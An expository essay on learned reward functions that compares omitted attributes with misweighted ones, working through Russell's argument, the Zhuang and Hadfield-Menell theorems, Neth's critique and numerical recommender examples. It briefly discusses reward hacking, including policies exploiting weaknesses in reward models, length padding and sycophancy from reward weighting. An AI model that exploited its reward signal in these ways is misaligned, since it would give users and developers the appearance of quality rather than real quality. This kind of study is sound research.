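# Omission versus misweighting as the failure mode of learned reward functions

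## How rewards are specified and three ways they can be wrong

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an AI system does, and training changes the system to increase that number. If the rule differs from what people value, training follows the rule. According to one classic argument about AI risk, strongly optimising a rule that leaves something out will drive the missing thing to an extreme. Engineers now fit many reward functions to human judgements instead of writing them down, and a function fitted that way probably includes the thing in some form. But the function may give it too much or too little weight, or a weight that the judgements didn't determine. How far the argument about omission applies to these errors is an open question.

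### Reward, policy and optimisation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it can switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action, for instance "on below 70, otherwise off". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, makes the actions that earned reward more frequent, and after many rounds the thermostat has a sensible rule. Optimisation is any procedure that looks for a policy with higher reward, and optimisation pressure is how far the procedure moves the policy in that direction.

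This reward leaves out the gas bill and the noise of a heater that clicks on and off all night. That is harmless if nobody minds either. If somebody does, the true reward, which would score outcomes as the people concerned value them, differs from the proxy reward, which is what training optimises. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that developers of large AI models never observe the true reward, so they build a proxy from human annotations, another AI system's labels or automatic checks.

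Some proxies are formulas that a person wrote. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a traffic controller whose true reward combines commute time with acceleration, since hard acceleration means more carbon emissions. The designer picks the attributes (the features of an outcome that the function responds to) and a weight for each, and anyone who reads the formula can inspect both choices.

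No one has a formula for a good paragraph of prose. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the difficulty to a change of domain. The optimisation methods came from control engineering, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy to run a machine. Researchers then applied them to language, where what people value is vague. People usually find it much easier to say which of two paragraphs they prefer than to write the ideal one. So developers show human labellers pairs of responses to the same prompt, record their choices and fit a function to them, called a reward model.

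### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every item a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the model predicts that 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, of judgements will favour A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

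Fitting works backwards from the choices to the scores. The choices are on record and the scores are unknown, so a computer adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices, taken together, are as probable as it can make them. In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the simplest case, in which the new layer multiplies each of the network's internal features by a weight and adds up the results. LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 such features. None of them is labeled "accuracy" or anything similar, so nobody can read the weights off a reward model as they can off the traffic formula.

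The reward model then stands in for the human judge. The language model that developers want to improve is now the policy. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, went through this with about 31,000 prompts. The danger is that labellers only ever compared a certain range of texts. As training moves the policy away from that range, the scores get less reliable, and Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may come to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of writing better responses. The common precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises

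average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and large when the new model often writes responses that the starting model would almost never write. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the exact policy that maximises this objective. Its probabilities are the starting model's, each multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled so that they sum to one. If one response scores a point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. As of 2026, a KL penalty of this kind was still the most popular way to restrain the policy in this sort of training. It limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, but it contains no information about which attributes matter, so a response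 with an undeserved high score still becomes more likely relative to the others.

### Russell's argument

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to a discussion on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he had asked for.

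A variable that the objective ignores can go to an extreme, rather than stay where it was, because it competes for resources with what the objective rewards. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, imagines a university department that measures its research by counting publications, regardless of their originality. Original work takes time that could go into another variation on an old paper. Every hour moved away from originality raises the count, so originality declines even though nobody in the department opposes it. Russell's qualifier "often" is necessary because an ignored variable that competes with nothing need not change, and one that happens to help the objective will improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of Russell's claim under assumptions that make the competition explicit.

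The 2014 statement is about incomplete objectives. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the broader difficulty of specifying objectives both completely and correctly, and proposes machines that stay uncertain about the true objective. Completeness and correctness can fail separately, since an objective may include everything that matters and still be wrong about how much each thing matters.

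### Three errors in a writing assistant

Take an AI writing assistant whose readers care about accuracy, clarity and length. Let accuracy and clarity each run from 0 to 10, and suppose the readers would like about 300 words. An invented true reward might be

3 × accuracy + 2 × clarity − (distance from 300 words) / 100

Omission means that the proxy reward does not depend on an attribute that matters. Without the first term, the proxy gives a draft with checked dates the same score as one with made-up dates. This does damage only when accuracy conflicts with something the proxy rewards, as when a qualifying clause makes a sentence true but a little harder to read. The proxy penalizes the loss of clarity but doesn't reward the accuracy, so training removes such clauses. Neth calls this a subset proxy and distinguishes it from one that includes all the right features but combines them wrongly,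 for instance by adding two quantities with equal weight when one matters more.

The other case is misweighting, where the proxy depends on the attribute but with the wrong size, sign or shape. The word comes from Pan and colleagues, who use it when the proxy and true reward capture the same considerations but give them different relative importance. Their classification has no separate category for omission. They list a simulated pandemic policy whose proxy omits political cost under "ontological" errors, which they define as using different considerations to capture the same concept.

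A weight has the wrong size if, for example, the proxy gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 instead of 3. Suppose an edit simplifies a paragraph, raising clarity by 2 points and lowering accuracy by 3. The true reward changes by 4 − 9 = −5, but the proxy changes by 4 − 1.5 = +2.5, so training favours an edit that the readers would reject. The error is in the trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that a reward function will exchange for a unit of another. The readers would give up at most two-thirds of a point of accuracy for a point of clarity, whereas the proxy's limit is four points. Developers often combine several reward models, so errors of size can also arise in how the models are weighted against each other. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on a set of reward signals and attributes the resulting behaviour partly to their relative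 weighting.

A weight with the wrong sign is worse than an omitted one. Labellers who do not know the subject may prefer a confident mistake to a correct answer that sounds odd, and if they do so often enough, the fitted weight on accuracy becomes negative. Training then lowers accuracy even where nothing else improves, whereas if accuracy were omitted, it would fall only where lowering it improved something else.

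A proxy can also get the shape of a reward wrong. Suppose it adds one point for every hundred words, without limit. A draft that grows from 100 words to 300 gains two points under both the proxy and the true reward. From 300 words to 1,000, the proxy rises by seven points while the true reward falls by seven. A developer who tested only drafts of up to 300 words would find no error. Wang and colleagues list excessive length among the typical ways language models exploit learned rewards.

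The third error is an undetermined weight. The training data fit many values of the weight equally well, so something other than the data sets it. In the simplest case, an attribute such as length is the same for both drafts in every pair. The length terms then cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a weight of +1, −1 or +50 predicts the recorded choices equally well. Liu and colleagues make the general point that comparisons can identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference between two scores.

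Attributes that always vary together cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. Asked who the South African president was, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the human judge preferred that answer. It was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, so the comparison doesn't show which of these attributes led to the preference, and adding more pairs with the same pattern wouldn't help.

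Suppose that in the writing assistant's data the preferred draft is always one point more accurate and one hundred words longer, with clarity equal, and that labellers choose it 95% of the time. That corresponds to a score difference of 3. Three reward models could each produce this difference: one with a weight of 3 on accuracy and 0 on each hundred words, one with weights of 0 and 3, and one with weights of 10 and −7. They agree on drafts like those in the data, but disagree when one draft is a point more accurate and a hundred words shorter than its rival. The first model scores that draft 3 points higher than its rival, the second 3 points lower, and the third 17 points higher.

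Fitting always produces a weight for an attribute, even when the data don't determine it. In that case, the weight depends on the network's starting values and the details of the fitting procedure. It may be zero, so that the reward model behaves as if someone had omitted the attribute, or it may be wrong in size or sign, or right by chance. More comparisons of the same kind will not help. They also don't correct a bias that the labellers share, because the data then determine the wrong weight, and each further comparison narrows the uncertainty around that value.

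Learning a reward weakens the premise of Russell's argument. A labeller who has never listed what makes a good draft still reacts to a date she knows is false, and a network with thousands of features can represent accuracy, clarity, length and much else. Complete omission should therefore become rarer, except for faults that labellers cannot detect. But a learned reward could still give accuracy a weight of 0.01 where readers would give it 3, and accuracy would probably not be much safer than if it had been omitted. Learning the reward may therefore replace Russell's problem with another that behaves the same way.

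## What the argument from omitted attributes proves

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's statement into a model in which the missing variables always go to an extreme, and worked out when this leaves people worse off. Their proofs are short, so it is easy to see which assumption each step needs and whether a learned reward would satisfy it.

### The model

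In the paper's model, a person wants an AI system, called the robot, to improve the world. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that the person cares about. The true reward, which the paper calls utility, goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same. People want some attributes, such as the length of a text, to be neither too high nor too low, so these have to enter the model as closeness to the ideal value.

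A state is possible only if a constraint function C is at or below zero. C rises strictly with every attribute, so every attribute uses up some of a common resource such as money, time or attention. Once the resource has run out, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The robot's proxy reward depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L), and the rest are called the unmentioned attributes. The proxy reward rises strictly with each of those J attributes. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of possible states. It can use any algorithm and take any route, as long as the proxy reward approaches its highest available value, or grows without bound if it has no upper limit.

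### Why unmentioned attributes end at their minimum

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the robot has settled where the proxy reward is as high as possible, but an unmentioned attribute, such as the diversity of content on a website, is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower diversity a little. The proxy reward stays the same, because it doesn't depend on diversity.
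2. The constraint function falls, because it rises and falls with every attribute. Some of the resource is now free.
3. Use it to raise a mentioned attribute, say ad revenue. The constraint function is continuous, so some small increase will fit.
4. The proxy reward is now higher than it was, although it was supposed to be as high as possible.

This is a contradiction, so diversity must have been at its lower bound. The same goes for every other unmentioned attribute.

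This proof does not use the true reward. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers proxies chosen for their correlation with what people care about. Suppose people care only about x but reward y because the two were correlated in the past. If x and y draw on the same resource, maximising y drives x to its lower bound, and the correlation disappears.

For the same reason, Theorem 1 does not show that anybody is worse off. In one of Neth's examples, the true reward is x + 2y, the proxy reward is y, and x + y can be at most 5. With lower bounds of zero, the robot ends at x = 0 and y = 5. The omitted attribute, x, is at its minimum, but the true reward is 10, the highest possible, because each unit of the resource adds 2 to the true reward if it goes to y and only 1 if it goes to x.

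### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is their sum. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Squaring makes −3 count as much toward this limit as 3, which the model doesn't allow, so let zero be the lower bound for each attribute. Ad revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer settles for a proxy reward, the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality.

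Suppose the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The true reward is 16. The squares add up to 80, so the robot has 20 units of slack and can raise revenue and engagement to 3.74 each without changing the other two. That brings the true reward to about 19.5. After that, the robot can increase the proxy reward only by reducing diversity or well-being. The table shows what happens when it reduces those two evenly.

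| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The best possible true reward is 20, with every attribute at 5. On this route the robot reaches that point but keeps going. The last step adds only 0.14 to revenue and engagement together and takes 2 from diversity and well-being. A robot that sacrificed well-being early might never raise the true reward above 16, but every route ends in the bottom row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each pair eventually produced a net loss.

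### How bad it can get

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level u of true reward, the states that satisfy the resource constraint (ignoring the lower bounds for now) and have a true reward of at least u must form a compact set. Here, that means a region that includes its own edge and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

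Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is equivalent to the following guarantee. For any level u, however low, any proxy reward, and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold such that if the attribute's lower bound is below it, optimising the proxy eventually reduces the true reward to u or lower.

The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the trade from Theorem 1. A continuous function on a compact set has a highest value, so some state in the collection has the highest proxy reward. If the lower bound permits the trade, lowering the unmentioned attribute from that state and raising a mentioned one produces a state with a higher proxy reward than anything in the collection. In that case, a robot that pushes the proxy reward towards its highest possible value must eventually leave the collection for good, and every possible state outside it has a true reward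 below u.

Another of Neth's examples shows how much beauty a robot can give up for a small gain in happiness. The true reward is happiness x plus beauty y, the proxy reward is x alone, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. If the lower bound on beauty is 0, the robot ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a true reward of 4.25. If the bound is −10, happiness ends at 4.32 and the true reward at −5.68, so the robot has given up ten units of beauty for 0.07 more units of happiness. Happiness can never go above 4.32, but with a low enough bound the robot would give up a thousand units of beauty to get slightly closer to that limit.

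How common are worlds like this? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a quantity they call sensitivity, the true reward gained per unit of resource put into an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the true reward and sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. Suppose U and C are both sums of separate contributions from each attribute, and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource. Then the compactness condition holds if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and approaches zero. This is roughly the condition of diminishing returns. The x + 2y example doesn't have diminishing returns, because a unit of resource is worth 1 in x and 2 in y no matter how much of either there already is.

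### Neth's critique

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for deriving harm from it. The condition is too weak in one respect, because it guarantees a loss only if some lower bound is low enough, and in a particular case it may not be. In the world of happiness and beauty, suppose both lower bounds are zero. If the robot starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, it ends at 4.25 and has done harm. If it starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, it also ends at 4.25, and people are slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases. The recommender example also has starting points that leave people slightly better off, such as (1, 1, 6, 6), which is worth 14 against a final 14.14.

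Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every true reward with a floor. If the true reward can't fall below some value, every state that satisfies the resource constraint is at least that good. The set of these states is unbounded when attributes have no lower bounds, since reducing an attribute never violates the constraint. Neth shows this by putting x + y through an S-shaped function, 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of states or the robot's behaviour. Starting from (3, 3), the true reward still falls, from 0.998 to 0.986. But compactness now fails, so Theorem 2 no longer guarantees a loss. This makes the theorem hard to apply to text, because a draft can hardly be worse than completely false and unreadable.

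Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state that maximises the true reward, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower bound is worse than the start.

By Theorem 1, if Minimal Balance holds, the robot's final state is not the best one. If Actual Balance holds, the final state is worse than doing nothing. In the two-attribute world, the best state has 3.32 of each attribute and is worth 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds whatever the starting point. The best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which is worth 6, but not at (2, 2), which is worth 4.

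The new conditions also require less precision about value. Rescaling value can make compactness fail even when the ranking of states stays the same, as the S-shaped function shows. Actual Balance depends only on that ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best.

Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the recommender that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), a feasible state with no diversity and 5.77 of each of the other three attributes totals 17.3, which is more than the starting total of 16. By symmetry, the same is true of well-being, so Actual Balance fails. The robot still ends at 14.1 because it loses both attributes at once. A test that fits this case would compare the start with the best state in which every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound.

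Neth also distinguishes two measures of loss, one comparing the robot's final state with the best possible state and the other comparing it with the starting state. For the recommender, the losses are 5.9 and 1.9. For the two-attribute world starting at (2, 2), they are 2.4 and −0.25, so people have gained something but much less than they could have. The first measure is also the most utility it would be worth giving up to find and maximise the true reward instead of a proxy.

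Whether Actual Balance holds is an empirical question, so no theorem can settle it. Neth argues for it on the grounds that the status quo is usually somewhat well-rounded. For example, if a department's papers currently have some significance, publishing only insignificant ones would be worse, however many there were. This is plausible for attributes that matter a lot, but less so for an attribute that contributes little or is already close to its minimum.

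### Changing the proxy along the way

Some of the damage is avoidable in theory. If the robot had to keep diversity and well-being unchanged, it would stop at 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person replace the proxy reward at regular intervals. Replacing the proxy helps only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never reduces an unmentioned attribute without gaining something in return. Otherwise, the plan with the best worst case is to switch the robot off immediately. With an efficient robot, a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivity improves the true reward, as long as the world stays close to its current state.

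In the recommender, revenue and engagement each start with a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being each start with 0.08, so the designer's choice of proxy was right at first. The four sensitivities are equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and beyond that point diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best possible state.

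Neth objects that this solution requires people to measure any attribute that might be needed and to know how much each one currently matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule, stopping when things get worse. People would then only need to tell whether the true reward is going up or down, but even this may be hard if the harm is delayed or has other causes.

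### Incomplete contracts

Economists had studied the same problem in people long before. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would align the worker's interests with the employer's by specifying the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write because the parties can't think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

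The argument from omission most closely resembles a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several tasks, only some of them measurable. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the incentive for the measurable task, in this case by paying a fixed salary. This suggests that a designer who can't reward an AI for considerate driving should perhaps reward it less for speed than would otherwise be ideal.

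Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract, since breaking the vase could mean paying damages, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Comparisons by human labellers could fill some of the same gaps in a reward model, provided that some of the recordings they compare contain a vase. A labeller who watches two recordings will probably prefer the one in which the vase survives.

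Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's analysis to AI systems trained against an evaluation. A system divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. The evaluation covers only some of these dimensions. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than what the designers want, drives the system's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than they ideally should, and typically get less.

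A system may put less effort into an omitted dimension without neglecting it completely. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, quality grows with the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one dimension, at its correct weight. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. If λ is 0.5, the system puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension and 20% into the other. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1. The omitted dimension still gets some effort because the system gives it a weight of 1 − λ, and because the first bit of effort there improves quality a lot. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model that weight is zero, and the attribute falls to its lower bound.

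### Assumptions that a learned reward may break

The most obvious of these assumptions is that the proxy reward doesn't depend at all on the omitted attributes. The first step of the proof of Theorem 1 lowers one of these attributes without reducing the proxy reward. If a reward model gives accuracy even a small positive weight, lowering accuracy reduces the reward, so optimization makes the trade only if the gain elsewhere is larger. Theorem 1 doesn't establish whether it will be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies proxies that include every attribute and differ from the true reward only in their trade-off rates.

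The argument also assumes that the proxy reward never stops rising with the attributes it includes. If the recommender's proxy gave no credit for revenue or engagement above 5, a robot at (5, 5, 5, 5) would gain nothing by cutting diversity. A learned score for clarity might level off like this or keep rising, and comparisons between ordinary drafts don't determine which.

The argument also assumes that attributes compete for a shared resource. When a language model writes an answer, words and computation are limited, and checking a fact may use up both. But if the model already has the right date, writing a wrong one saves neither, so the argument gives no reason to expect accuracy to fall. Some attributes even improve together. In Wang and Huang's example, reasoning effort makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so evaluating coherence alone would still produce some accuracy.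 They add that neglect persists wherever the link between the attributes is imperfect. The theorems assume the opposite extreme, that every attribute always competes with every other. Text probably falls between these extremes, to a degree that differs for each pair of attributes.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorems, the proxy reward is fixed. A developer can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and refit the reward model, which resembles the updating scheme above. But that scheme requires someone to know which attributes currently matter most, and labellers supply that information only about faults they notice.

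The last assumption is optimisation to the limit. Both theorems describe where the robot ends up, and Neth notes that they do not cover how fast it gets there. In the table, a designer who stopped the robot anywhere before the fifth row would have been better off than at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a general result for an optimiser with a KL penalty. However little information about the true reward a designer can convey, some proxy and some positive level of optimisation pressure will beat the starting policies on average, provided that those policies are not always equally good. They also write that it remains unclear how easy it is to avoid scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. The result guarantees that a safe level of pressure exists, but a developer needs some measure of the true reward to find it. In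 the recommender, that means tracking diversity and well-being, which the designer left out because they were hard to measure.

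## What follows when every attribute is present but wrongly weighted

A learned reward probably gives every attribute some weight, so lowering any attribute reduces the reward, whereas in the proof about omission, lowering an omitted attribute did not. The damage optimisation does then depends on how far off the weights are and which trade-offs between attributes are possible.

### Wrong weights in the recommender world

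The content recommender that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used to illustrate omission can also show what a wrong weight does. Their paper doesn't cover this case, so the arithmetic here is an extension of their model. The true reward is still the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state is therefore worth 20, and the starting state is worth 16. The designer now includes all four attributes in the proxy reward but counts revenue and engagement double, so the weights are (2, 2, 1, 1).

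When there are already s units of an attribute, adding one more raises the proxy reward by the attribute's weight w and uses about 2s units of the resource. If w/(2s) were higher for revenue than for diversity, the robot could raise the proxy reward by moving some of the resource from diversity to revenue. It stops when the ratio is the same for all four attributes, so the amounts end up proportional to the weights. With weights of (2, 2, 1, 1), the robot produces 6.32 units each of revenue and engagement and 3.16 each of diversity and well-being. The true reward is then 18.97, so a twofold error in the weights loses about 5% of the best possible reward.

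The table gives the outcome for weights (r, r, 1, 1), where r is the factor by which the designer overweights revenue and engagement.

| r | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 18.97 |
| 3 | 6.71 | 2.24 | 17.89 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 16.00 |
| 10 | 7.04 | 0.70 | 15.48 |
| 100 | 7.07 | 0.07 | 14.28 |
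| diversity and well-being omitted | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 |

The true reward ends below its starting value of 16 only if r is greater than 7. Once the weighting error reaches a hundredfold, the outcome is hard to tell apart from that of omitting an attribute.

Diversity survives a low weight here because, under the resource constraint, cutting it frees less resource as it shrinks. The rate is ten units of resource per unit of diversity when there are 5 units of diversity, but only 0.2 when there is 0.1. At that point even a small weight makes further cuts not worthwhile, whereas with no weight any gain elsewhere justifies them. A negative weight leads to the same final state as omission, because diversity can't fall below zero in this world, though the robot would start cutting it sooner.

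### Attributes that nobody can do without

The recommender can lose at most 5.86 points because people in that example accept revenue as a substitute for diversity at a constant rate. Suppose instead that every attribute is indispensable. A budget of one unit is divided among the attributes, with xᵢ going to attribute i. The true reward is the sum of pᵢ log xᵢ, where the weights pᵢ add up to one. Each doubling of a given attribute adds the same amount to the true reward, which falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero. The proxy reward has the same form but uses different weights qᵢ. The loss follows from these definitions in four steps, which are again a worked illustration and not a published result about reward models.

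1. A little more of attribute i adds qᵢ/xᵢ to the proxy reward per unit of budget. The optimiser stops when this is equal for all attributes, which happens when xᵢ = qᵢ.
2. The true reward of that split is the sum of pᵢ log qᵢ.
3. By the same reasoning, the best split is xᵢ = pᵢ, with a true reward equal to the sum of pᵢ log pᵢ.
4. The loss is the difference, the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This is the KL divergence again, here between the true weights and the proxy weights.

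If four attributes matter equally, each true weight is 0.25. Proxy weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) then give a loss of 0.22 (using natural logarithms), which is as bad as throwing away 20% of the budget and dividing the rest correctly. Weights of (0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01) give a loss of 1.27, equivalent to throwing away 72%. Cutting the two small weights by another factor of ten adds about 1.1 to the loss, and setting any weight to zero makes the loss infinite.

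Omission is therefore the limiting case of misweighting. As an attribute's weight shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches that of omitting the attribute, whether that is a loss of 5.86 points or an unlimited loss. In both worlds the outcome changes smoothly with the weight, so a small error in the weight causes a small loss.

Under the formula, the loss also depends heavily on whether an attribute has too much weight or too little. Suppose the proxy gives 5% of its weight to a spurious feature, such as flattery, that people don't value at all, and divides the other 95% correctly. The optimiser spends 5% of the budget on flattery, and the loss is 0.05. Giving a near-zero weight to an attribute that matters can do far more harm. The loss in this world is at most the logarithm of the largest ratio pᵢ/qᵢ, so if every attribute has at least half its proper weight, the loss is at most 0.69.

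### A proxy with the wrong shape

So far the proxy and the true reward have had the same shape. Now suppose that people value two attributes with diminishing returns, so the true reward is √x + √y, and that x and y share a budget of 100. The learned reward, 1.01x + y, is linear with almost perfect weights. Each unit of budget moved from y to x adds 0.01 to the proxy reward, no matter how little y is left, so the optimiser puts the whole budget into x. This gives a true reward of 10, which is 29% less than the 14.14 from the best split. If the proxy had the right shape and the same weights, 1.01√x + √y, the optimiser would split the budget 50.5 to 49.5, and the true reward would be less than 0.001 below its maximum.

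A reward model can cause this without being exactly linear. Suppose the proxy is 1.1xᵃ + yᵃ, where the exponent a sets how quickly returns diminish. The optimiser then sets x/y to 1.1^(1/(1 − a)), so an exponent close to 1 greatly magnifies the 10% error in the weight.

| Exponent a of the proxy | Budget for x | Budget for y | True reward (best 14.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 54.8 | 45.2 | 14.13 |
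| 0.9 | 72.2 | 27.8 | 13.77 |
| 0.99 | 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.08 |
| 1 (linear) | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

Stuart Armstrong's AI Alignment Forum post *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) made diminishing returns central to the question. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Armstrong's robot can step left or right and is uncertain between two reward functions. One gives reward for each turn on the left square, the other for each turn on the right. The robot maximises the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, so the probabilities act as the weights of a proxy reward. It walks to the square rewarded by the slightly more probable function and stays there permanently.

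Armstrong argues that staying on one square is the right policy if both rewards are linear, even though it looks like a typical case of overoptimisation, because walking back and forth wastes turns on the square in between. Someone who cared about only one of the rewards, and didn't yet know which was more probable, would also choose this policy over dividing the time fairly. But if each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the last, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares. Armstrong concludes that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have diminishing returns. In his example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

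His remedy is to build diminishing returns explicitly into what the system learns. One commenter replied that the exact rate would be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could lead to somewhat milder versions of the same problem. In the table, the outcome is somewhat milder with an exponent of 0.9, but hardly milder with 0.99.

Armstrong also gives a geometric account based on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which one reward can't improve without making another worse. If the frontier bulges outward, some compromises do well on both rewards, and a small change in weights moves the optimum a short way along the curve. If it is flat, every compromise is only a mixture of the extremes, and a small change can move the optimum from one end to the other. The frontier in the recommender world is part of a sphere, which explains the gentle losses there, while a linear proxy with a fixed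 budget has a flat frontier. Another commenter thought that real frontiers would often have both curved and flat stretches, and that the curved stretches would usually keep a policy from concentrating on a single objective.

The frontier also depends on how the rewards interact. In variants of the robot's world, concentrating on one square does less harm when each square gives some reward under both functions, and more harm when the square rewarded under one function is penalized under the other. Armstrong's example of such a conflict is keeping people happy versus negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering counts.

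### The angle between two rewards

Economists can sum up an error in many weights as a single number, the cosine of the angle between the true and proxy weights when each list is treated as an arrow. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 if the two lists are proportional to each other and 0 if the arrows are at right angles. The angle measures both misweighting and omission. The proxy weights (2, 2, 1, 1) are 18° from the true weights (1, 1, 1, 1), while (1, 1, 0, 0), which omits two attributes, is 45° from them. In the recommender world, the share of the best reward that remains equals the cosine, which is 0.949 for the misweighted proxy and 0.707 for the one that omits two attributes.

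In the economic model, an employer can't pay a worker for the true value of several tasks and pays according to a performance measure instead. Feltham and Xie worked out the resulting surplus in 1994, and Baker proposed the cosine as a measure of distortion in 2000. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how the two fit together. Effort on task i is worth dᵢ to the employer and adds yᵢ to the performance measure, and the worker's cost is half the sum of squared efforts. If the employer pays s for each point on the measure, the worker does best to put effort s·yᵢ into task i. Choosing the best s gives a surplus, meaning the value of the work minus its cost, of

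(sum of dᵢyᵢ)² / (2 × sum of yᵢ²)

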